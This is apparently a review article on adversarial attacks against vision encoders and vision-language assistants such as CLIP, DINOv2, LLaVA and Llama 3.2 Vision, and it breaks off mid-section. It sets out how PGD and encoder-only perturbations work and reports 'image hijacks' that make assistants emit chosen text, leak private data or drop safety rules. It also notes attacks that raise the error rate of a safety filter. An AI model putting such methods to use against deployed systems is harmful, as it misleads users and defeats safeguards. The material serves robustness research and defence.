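# Adversarial vulnerability of large vision and vision-language models

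## The models, the attacks and the terms used to test them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to see, even when comparing the two versions. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently showed how to compute such inputs in 2013. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

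The classifiers in the early studies had learned a fixed list of categories from one labelled collection of pictures. Many vision systems now start from a foundation model, which its developers train once on very broad data and others reuse for many tasks. This broad pretraining helps a model with pictures unlike those in its training data, so it may also make the model harder to fool on purpose. But many systems use the same few models, often with public weights, so an attacker can study the part they share.

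### From pixels to embeddings

Most of these models read images with a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts a picture into square patches. A picture of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 picture cut into 14-pixel squares yields 256. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a vector, then adds a learned vector for the patch's position. It places one extra vector, the class token, in the sequence with the patch vectors. The sequence passes through a stack of layers that use self-attention to mix information between all positions, and the final state of the class token serves as the summary of the image. Because every position can influence every other, a change in one corner can affect the whole summary. Anyone who has the weights can calculate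 how a small change in any pixel would affect the output, which is all that the attacks below require.

CLIP pairs an image encoder of this kind with a text encoder. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each step the encoders process N images and N captions, which makes N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them) for the real pairs and lowers it for the rest. For image i, the probability that the model assigns to caption j is

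p(j | i) = exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ),

where u and v are the image and text embeddings and τ is a learned temperature. The contrastive loss is −log p(i | i), averaged over the batch and combined with the same quantity computed from captions to images. OpenAI used batches of 32,768, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions competing with the right one.

CLIP can classify images into new categories without retraining. The user writes the categories as phrases such as "a photo of a truck", the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and CLIP picks the category whose embedding is closest to that of the image. The text embeddings thus serve as the weights of a linear classifier. This zero-shot classification reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, though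 Radford and colleagues found it weak on satellite pictures and German traffic signs. The margins between categories can be thin. Training multiplies the cosine similarities by 1/τ, a factor that OpenAI capped at 100. At that factor, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity amounts to odds of about 20 to 1 between two categories, so an attacker can change the label by turning the image embedding far enough to overcome that small lead.

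Multimodal assistants, language models that also take images as input and answer in free text, can be built on CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, an open assistant from Liu, Li and colleagues' *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), passes the picture through CLIP's vision transformer to get features Z. A learned matrix W converts these into vectors H = W·Z of the same size as the language model's word embeddings, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, keeping the encoder's weights fixed throughout. The language model receives the picture only through this public encoder, so a perturbation computed on the encoder alone can corrupt the language model's input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language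 models, still presents LLaVA as the minimal template, with a small neural network in place of the single matrix. Commercial assistants may read images differently.

### Why small changes add up

An adversarial perturbation δ is the difference between the original image x and the altered image x + δ. Most studies restrict it by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions such as 4/255. At that budget, a value of 128 can become anything from 124 to 132. The budget only roughly approximates what people fail to notice. For example, a sticker on a road sign far exceeds any such budget but may still arouse no suspicion. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted this kind of budget in *Towards Deep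 Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but called for fuller measures of perceptual similarity.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The attacker moves every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that all the changes push the score the same way. With n values and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At ε = 4/255 and m = 0.001, the score shifts by about 2.4, though each value contributes less than 0.00002 on average. If the score is the log-odds of one category against another, this shift is enough to cut the model's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 27%.

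Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the example have the same size, random signs typically move the score by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than the signs an attacker would choose. Good performance on grainy photos is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist an attack.

This account is incomplete because real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict its basic assumption: images and their attacked versions lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network's output was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The counting argument still holds, since an attacker can still combine small changes to many inputs. But the most damaging direction shifts as the attack changes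 the image, so a good attack has to keep recomputing it.

### Searching for the perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. The attacker chooses a loss function L that is high when the model is wrong, then follows these steps.

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
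3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then try other random starts and keep the most damaging result.

The update in steps 2 to 4 is x ← Clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))), where y is the correct label. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image. The loss L can be the cross-entropy over the candidate phrases for an attack on CLIP, or a function of the probabilities of the words in the answer for an attack on an assistant.

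Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients will do much better than PGD. Their experiments used small images of digits and objects, and even for those images the results support only a conjecture. Because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD fails, PGD gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack within a stated budget.

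### What the attacker has and wants

In its basic form, PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that it is computed with full access to the target model's weights and gradients. NIST defends studying attackers with this much access on the ground that it tests a system against the worst case. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on an accessible surrogate model and use it against the target. This transfer attack works to the extent that the two models make similar errors. Alternatively, the attacker can query the target itself with many slightly different images. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from the differences between them. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

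Foundation models blur these categories. A company may keep its finished system secret but build it on a public encoder, so outsiders have access to some of the system's weights. NIST calls such partial knowledge grey-box.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, f(x′) ≠ y, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer t, f(x′) = t. On a benchmark with many similar categories, an untargeted success may mean only that the model mistook one breed of dog for another. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks usually report targeted results, while papers proposing defences usually report untargeted ones. In each case this is the harder test of the paper's own claim, but it means that success rates from the two literatures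 are not directly comparable. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that disrupts a model on many different images. It takes even more work to find, but the attacker can then reuse it without a new computation for each image.

Many defences have failed once attackers took them into account. A fixed attack is the same against every defence, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of these had already been tested against attacks that their inventors considered adaptive. One of the thirteen replaced the network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one, so that gradients carried no useful information. Ordinary gradient search stalls on such a model, but other methods can still find adversarial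 images.

Attackers now have routine ways around some defences. If a defence cleans the image with a step that has no usable gradient, the attacker can often compute the gradient as though that step did nothing. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. How informative a defence's score is therefore depends on how much effort someone has put into breaking the defence.

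### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current weights on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the attacked images. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss low enough for a given image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model on that image. However, PGD only approximates the maximum, and the formula doesn't cover perturbations outside the budget. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories,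 kept 46% accuracy against a strong white-box attack. They also found that robust networks needed considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Later methods for CLIP and for assistants keep the min-max form but change the loss.

### Natural shift and a deliberate opponent

People use "robustness" for two different properties, and many disputes about foundation models come from confusing them. The first is average performance under natural shifts, which are changes in images that no attacker designed, such as weather, blur or a new camera. The second is resistance to an attacker, which depends on how the model performs on the worst image the attacker can produce.

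CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from the first property. Earlier ImageNet classifiers were much less accurate on seven sets of newly collected images than on ImageNet itself, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP narrowed this gap by up to 75%. They listed adversarial attacks separately, as synthetic shifts. This separation is justified because a CLIP model that classifies 77.5% of one of these sets correctly scores 0% on it under attack at 4/255, as Wang, Xie and colleagues report in *Double Visual Defense* (2025).

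The name of that set, ImageNet-A, adds to the confusion because the A stands for "adversarial" but the images are ordinary, unaltered photographs. Its compilers chose them because an earlier network, ResNet-50, had misclassified them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) uses "natural adversarial" for both these photographs and pictures of objects with misleading words attached. Adding the words is an attack, but a pixel budget does not describe it. In the paper's audit of 22 models, adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP did worse than plain CLIP on both kinds of picture, so a gain against small perturbations can come with worse performance on other images.

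An older and larger comparison gave a similar result. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Because models that are more accurate on the standard test are generally more accurate on shifted images too, they measured effective robustness, ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), which is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard test. The two kinds of robustness are still somewhat related. On a test with nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models beat the prediction by 6.7 points on average. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that, among the ResNet-50 models, accuracy on those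 frames was still 8.5 points below that of the network without adversarial training.

For a military user of image recognition, the value of a test result depends on whether the test covered natural shifts or deliberate attacks. Such a user might want software to pick out vehicles or aircraft in drone and satellite images, while the other side has good reason to hide a real target or make a harmless object look like one. A system can pass every test against natural shifts, such as haze or a new sensor, and still fail against people who study it, watch what it misses and change their methods. These attackers may lack the weights of the deployed classifier but have those of the public encoder it is built on. Attacks on image models also extend to radar, infrared and lidar data, and attackers can work without gradients. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers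 examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

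## Full-access attacks on undefended encoders and assistants

### CLIP's accuracy falls to zero

LLaVA-1.5 processes images with the version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes 336-by-336-pixel inputs. Wang and colleagues found that this encoder classifies 76.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly in the zero-shot setting, but none under a white-box attack at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy fell to 0% on all fifteen image collections they attacked, using 1,000 images from each. Before the attack, its accuracy was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

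The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps on each of two loss functions. PGD gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but here that limit is zero, so robust accuracy on the tested images must also be zero at this budget. Sampling error matters little. If CLIP resisted the attack on just 0.3% of images, a sample of 1,000 would contain no such image only about one time in twenty.

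A small change in similarity can overturn a confident prediction. Suppose that an image embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a truck" and 0.24 with "a photo of a bus". CLIP multiplies these by 100, giving scores of 28 and 24, so the probability of "truck" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If an attacker lowers the first similarity by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, both become 0.26, and any further shift toward "bus" changes the label.

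The original gap of 0.04 also corresponds to a small angle. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the image embedding lies arcsin(0.04/√(2 − 2 × 0.7)), or about 3 degrees, from the boundary between them. Attacks can turn a model's features much further. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared the features that LLaVA's language model receives from an image with those it receives from the attacked copy, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.53, or an angle of about 58 degrees. These are features of individual patches, not the summary embedding that CLIP classifies, but they come from the same encoder.

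### Attacks that need no label or task

An attack on zero-shot classification uses the candidate phrases and the correct label. An attacker who knows only that a system contains a certain public encoder has neither. The attacker can still look for the perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from its original value:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where f is the encoder. The formula contains no label, caption or task. Whatever the application does with the embedding, it now starts from a wrong one.

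Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested how much damage this does. They first subtracted the average embedding of a set of images, because some encoders' embeddings all lie far from the origin, which makes raw cosine similarities uninformative. They then ran 50 steps of PGD, holding the total distortion to a typical change of about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. Their main target was DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They kept its weights fixed and trained separate output layers for classification and segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of the area they cover together. The results for the smallest DINOv2 model were as follows.

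| What the attack aims at | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Output of the classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Output of the segmentation layer | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token of the encoder | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch vectors of the encoder | 0.1 | 11.6 |

An attack aimed at one task harms that task most, but an attack on segmentation leaves two-fifths of the classifications intact. The attack on the patch vectors uses neither task's output layer, yet it nearly matches the strongest attack on each task. The same classifier had kept 94.5% accuracy on heavily blurred images and 95.8% after strong JPEG compression, so tests with ordinary image damage had not revealed the weakness.

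The attacks also reduced performance on other tasks. In a search for photographs of the same building, average precision on the easiest queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs, fell from 56% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a multimodal assistant, through its image encoder alone, without running its much larger language model. Its caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions that people wrote. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing without the picture would get about half of them right.

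*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) added attention as a second target alongside the embedding. In a vision transformer, each row of the attention matrix lists how heavily one patch draws on every other patch. For each row in the last layer, the attack minimizes the product of the original weights and the new ones, which moves attention from patches with high original weights to those with low ones. A second term pushes the embedding away from its original value, and the attack rescales the two terms at every step so that they count equally.

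At ε = 2/255, this attack on a smaller CLIP model kept the correct caption out of the top ten results for 99.3% of the images in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. At 8/255, perturbations computed on CLIP cut the COCO CIDEr score of BLIP-2, another assistant, from 1.29 to 0.07 (without the usual factor of 100). Captions for attacked photographs of food and a skier included "a bunch of grapes in a glass of water". With DINOv2, the segmentation score fell from 0.42 to 0.008, slightly below the score under a specialized segmentation attack.

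Knowing the target task still helps an attacker in some cases. Silva and colleagues' attack raised the error of a depth-estimation model from 0.49 to 1.46, while an attack designed for depth estimation raised it to 2.60. Within their method, attacking the embedding did more damage to classification and retrieval, while attacking attention did more damage to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. They attribute the difference to the last three tasks needing detailed information about the spatial relations between parts of the picture.

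An attacker can compute a perturbation once and use it against every system that shares the same encoder. A defender therefore gains little from keeping an application's purpose secret if the encoder is public and unmodified. These experiments do not show that a single image breaks every system, because the tasks ran on several encoders and each encoder needed its own perturbation.

### From the encoder to the assistant

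*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) summarizes three studies from 2023 that showed altered images could control an assistant's output. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo, an open assistant, produce captions they had chosen, with changes as small as 1/255. Carlini and colleagues found that altered images could control models trained to refuse harmful requests, although the text attacks of the time often failed on such models. Bailey and colleagues used "image hijacks" to make a version of LLaVA output a chosen message, leak private information, drop its safety rules or accept false facts, and each type of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. They allowed much larger changes than Schlarmann and Hein needed, up to 64/255, and *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that Carlini and colleagues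 also allowed large perturbations.

Later tests achieved this degree of control with small perturbations. Wang and colleagues chose six target texts, including advice to sell one's stocks and a link to a website, and tried to make an undefended LLaVA output each one for ten different photographs. All sixty attempts succeeded at 4/255 with 5,000 steps of Auto-PGD. Making the model produce a particular sentence unrelated to the picture is much harder than making it give a wrong answer.

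Most of these attacks compute gradients through the entire assistant, including billions of language-model weights, and require knowing the user's question in advance. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, found that an image altered to spoil captions did little harm to question answering, and vice versa. They therefore attacked only the encoder, as Pulfer and colleagues did, and targeted the patch features because LLaVA passes these, but not the class token, to its language model.

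The original LLaVA's conversion of patch features Z into language-model input, H = W·Z, explains why the perturbation gets through. If the attack changes Z by an amount of size Δ, then

‖change in H‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · Δ,

where σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the factor by which W stretches the direction it stretches least. Unless W flattens some direction completely, it cannot filter the change out. The bound guarantees only that the input to the language model changes, not that the answer becomes wrong. It also assumes a single matrix, while LLaVA-1.5 has a small neural network in that place.

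Mei and colleagues ran their experiments on LLaVA-1.5. For the version with a 7-billion-parameter language model, attacking the class token at 4/255 lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking the patch features lowered it to 7.1. The strongest attack on the full model lowered the score to 3.1, but they estimated that it would take 41.9 hours on the COCO captions, compared with 8.5 hours for theirs.

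Question answering held up better than captioning under the encoder attack. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 75.6% to 37.6% on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, while its caption score dropped from 119.2 to 6.5. Mei and colleagues found that the model gave more attention to the user's text when answering questions than when writing captions. A question such as "What colour is the banana?" already suggests its answer, so some of the remaining accuracy probably doesn't depend on the picture.

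### LLaVA against Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision to test whether a newer and more extensively trained assistant resists white-box attacks better. Llama has a larger image encoder, and its language model takes in image information through additional attention layers instead of receiving converted patches as input. Meta trained it on about 6 billion image-text pairs, compared with roughly 750,000 examples for the original LLaVA. Fox and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from VQA v2 and ran untargeted PGD on each question's image, leaving the text unchanged. The table gives the accuracy at each budget and, in brackets, the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack removed.

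| Budget ε | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Llama 3.2 Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 (8% lost) | 36.2 (15% lost) |
| 8/255 | 79.0 (10% lost) | 33.0 (23% lost) |
| 16/255 | 76.8 (12% lost) | 36.2 (15% lost) |
| 128/255 | 67.4 (23% lost) | 37.4 (13% lost) |
| 255/255 | 51.4 (41% lost) | 31.4 (25% lost) |

The last figure for Llama comes from a repeated run in which its accuracy without an attack was 41.6%. Its largest loss in the whole experiment was 10.4 points, at 4/255, while LLaVA lost up to 36 points. Fox and colleagues concluded that the model with higher accuracy without an attack was less robust, and that benchmark scores therefore do not indicate how well a model resists attack.

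CLIP's fall from 76.6% to 0% shows that the general warning is sound, but the ranking of the two models is weak. It rests mainly on the two largest budgets, at which anyone could see the changes to the images. At 2, 8 and 16/255, Llama lost a larger share of its accuracy than LLaVA did. Llama was also not working normally. It failed on more than half of the questions before any attack, while Meta reports 75.2% accuracy on this benchmark. Fox and colleagues suspect their prompt format, image preparation or generation settings. Because of this low starting accuracy, Llama had fewer correct answers to lose.

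The attack seems to have been weak. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack cannot do worse when its budget grows. Yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, a difference at the edge of the sampling error. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, and LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly. At the smallest budget, PGD took only five steps, each a quarter of the budget, so it had little chance to refine the perturbation. The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer or formed part of one, so "not sure" would pass where the accepted answer was "no".

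Stronger attacks reduce LLaVA-1.5's accuracy much further. The encoder attack of Mei and colleagues halved the accuracy of the same 13-billion-parameter model at 4/255. On the smaller version, Malik and colleagues ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255 against one accepted answer per question, and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 26.3%. They then targeted several accepted answers, because a model driven away from "sofa" may still score with "couch". They also used more precise arithmetic to attack the images the model still answered correctly, and accuracy fell to 0%. With a similar staged attack, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and to 0% at 4/255, and Wang and colleagues got 0.3% at 4/255. The 79.0% that LLaVA kept at 8/255 in the comparison with Llama therefore reflects the weakness of that attack more than the robustness of LLaVA.

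These results include no equally strong test of Llama 3.2 Vision, so its true robust accuracy may be far below 33%. Meta's evaluation of a related model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, gives some reason to expect this. Meta built that model to catch harmful exchanges with Llama 3.2 Vision. According to Fox and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 raised the filter's misclassification rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

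Some newer assistants appear harder to attack with the same tools. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) ran three gradient-based attacks on assistants acting as agents in a simulated online shop. The attacks succeeded 52.6% to 66.9% of the time against LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% to 15.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL, an open assistant from Alibaba. Paredes La Torre takes the gap as a sign of meaningful differences in architecture. Given the experience with LLaVA, a low success rate from a few standard attacks is only provisional evidence of resistance, whereas a high rate is conclusive evidence of vulnerability because each success is an image that the model gets wrong.

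### What an outsider would still need

White-box experiments show that harmful perturbations exist close to almost every image, but not that an outsider can find one. In the comparison of LLaVA and Llama, the attacker had all the weights, knew the exact question and delivered the altered pixels directly to the model. An attacker who targets the encoder does not need to know the question, but still needs the weights and a way to deliver the pixels directly.

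Attacks are much stronger when the attacker has access to the model's weights. When Silva and colleagues compared attacks on CLIP's zero-shot classification at 8/255, several white-box methods reduced accuracy to 0%, while two methods that estimate gradients from queries left it above 40%. Perturbations computed on one model also do much less harm to a model with different weights. Silva and colleagues' attack kept CLIP from ranking the correct caption first for 99% of images in one collection, but the same altered images caused this error in only 2.4% of cases for ALBEF, another image-text model. Mei and colleagues found that even at 16/255, images altered to fool CLIP lowered the caption score of Qwen-VL, a predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, only from 138.5 to 131.2, though they lowered MiniGPT-4's score much more, from 96.7 to 55.2.

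An attacker can improve these odds by choosing the surrogate model well. When Mei and colleagues computed the perturbations on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, Qwen-VL's score fell to about 102. Their explanation is that a robust encoder forces the attack to make broader changes to the image's features, and that other models respond to those changes too.

Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped, and many systems resize an image before the encoder processes it. An attacker who knew about the resizing could account for it when computing the perturbation, but Pulfer and colleagues did not test this.

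Systems that use a public encoder's weights with little or no change are the most exposed. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 and tested them on versions they had adapted to ImageNet. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights in place and trains small additional matrices, accuracy under attack was 10.4%. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, it was 92.4%. The higher figure applies only to images made for the public encoder, and an attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could run the attack again on those.

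## Do architecture, size and training data make models more robust?

White-box attacks cut the accuracy of CLIP, DINOv2 and LLaVA to zero or close to it. Unlike older image classifiers, these models use transformers instead of convolutions. Most are also larger, and their training data contains far more images. If any of these changes made a model harder to attack, a defender could gain some protection just by choosing the right encoder.

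### Transformers against convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers compute each feature from a few neighbouring pixels. In a vision transformer, every image patch can influence every other from the first layer. Results from 2021 conflict on which design resists attacks better, largely because the models compared also differed in other ways.

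Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested public models as released, each with its own training recipe. They argued that a single recipe could favour some models. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and AutoAttack, a standard test that combines two versions of PGD with another gradient-based attack and an attack that only queries the model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of their models.

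| Model | Type | Extra pretraining images | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | Transformer | None | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 14 million | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer | None | 79.3 | 43.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 14 million | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
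| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | None | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolutional | None | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-swsl | Convolutional | 940 million | 81.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | Transformer with local windows | None | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At the smallest attack budget, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d kept 13.2%, although the two were equally accurate without an attack. ViT-S/16 had about twice as many parameters and 14 million extra training images, but these advantages cannot explain the whole gap, because DeiT-S had neither and still kept 43.1%.

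However, the transformers lead only at perturbation budgets too small to matter much. A budget of 0.001 is about 0.26/255 on the usual scale, roughly a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the attacked picture in such a file would round the perturbation away. At 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the accuracy of all the models was at or near zero.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier comparisons had set large transformers against small convolutional networks and trained them differently. They compared DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (about 25 million), training both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data. Without an attack, the models reached 76.8% and 76.9% accuracy. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, a gap of only about four points.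 At ε = 4/255, both scored zero. The DeiT-S that Shao and colleagues tested had kept nearly twice as much accuracy at ε = 0.001 as this one did. The two had almost the same architecture but different training recipes, so the recipe probably accounts for much of the lead that Shao and colleagues found.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a single attack step per image to save compute. DeiT-S reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. The difference came from the activation function, the nonlinear operation applied between layers. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Adversarial training relies on gradients, and the corner makes them less useful. With GELU in place of ReLU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%.

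They found a similar explanation for attacks with visible patches. An attack that pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the picture left DeiT-S with 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 19.7%. But the DeiT-S recipe included CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another and so trains the network on images containing foreign patches. After training with CutMix, ResNet-50 reached 49.1%.

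Bai and colleagues could not match the two training recipes completely. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the optimizer used for DeiT-S. DeiT-S trained stably with ResNet-50's optimizer and weaker data augmentation, but lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy. DeiT-S also failed under its own recipe until they introduced the strong augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Their result therefore shows that the two architectures can reach the same robustness when developers tune the training for each one.

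Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in a larger comparison, *Robust ART*. They trained 49 architectures from 15 families with the same schedule and light augmentation, though they too had to use different optimizers for transformers and convolutional networks. Transformers took the top five places under AutoAttack, while convolutional networks did best on most tests of natural shift. By contrast, Bai and colleagues had found that the transformer DeiT-S beat the convolutional ResNet-50 on all three of their natural-shift tests.

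The light augmentation probably explains much of this conflict, because transformers need strong augmentation to learn well from ImageNet alone. Under the shared recipe, a ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% accuracy on unaltered photographs and scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C, a test with blur, noise and simulated weather. When Tang and colleagues used a recipe designed for transformers, these scores rose to 75.1% and 41.5. ResNet-50 had scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, 41.4, under the shared recipe. However, the ViT-B/16's worst-case score against several attacks at the smallest budgets fell from 22.3% to 18.7% with the new recipe.

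The adversarial ranking of vision transformers and convolutional networks also depended on the attack and its budget. Vision transformers beat ResNets under AutoAttack but lost to them under the single-step fast gradient sign method. Under PGD, DeiT beat the convolutional network ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. ViT-B/16 had a worst-case score of 0.06% at middle budgets (2/255 for attacks that limit each pixel's change). Mixing adversarial images into its training raised that score to 22.3%, a far larger gain than any architecture alone provided.

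Later work mostly supports the view that training matters more than architecture. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, attributes many early claims that transformers are more robust to comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues in which transformers were not consistently more robust than convolutional networks after ordinary training. It also cites a 2024 method by Dingeto and Kim that made transformers more robust than convolutional networks by adding a regularization term.

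The most recent figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested adversarially trained models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 4/255. A small vision transformer with 22.8 million parameters kept 49.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a ConvNeXt with 28.6 million kept 50.1%. Both came from the same 2023 project, and both scored 73.4% without an attack. The 0.6-point difference is well within sampling error for 1,000 images. ConvNeXt had led by 3.3 points under 100 steps of PGD alone, a weaker test, but AutoAttack removed most of that lead. Two versions of another transformer, Swin-B, scored 38.8% and 53.1%. They had the same number of parameters but came from different research teams, so training choices alone can change accuracy by 14 points.

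### Why the answer depends on the attack

Researchers have attributed some of these reversals to the spatial frequencies each architecture relies on. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

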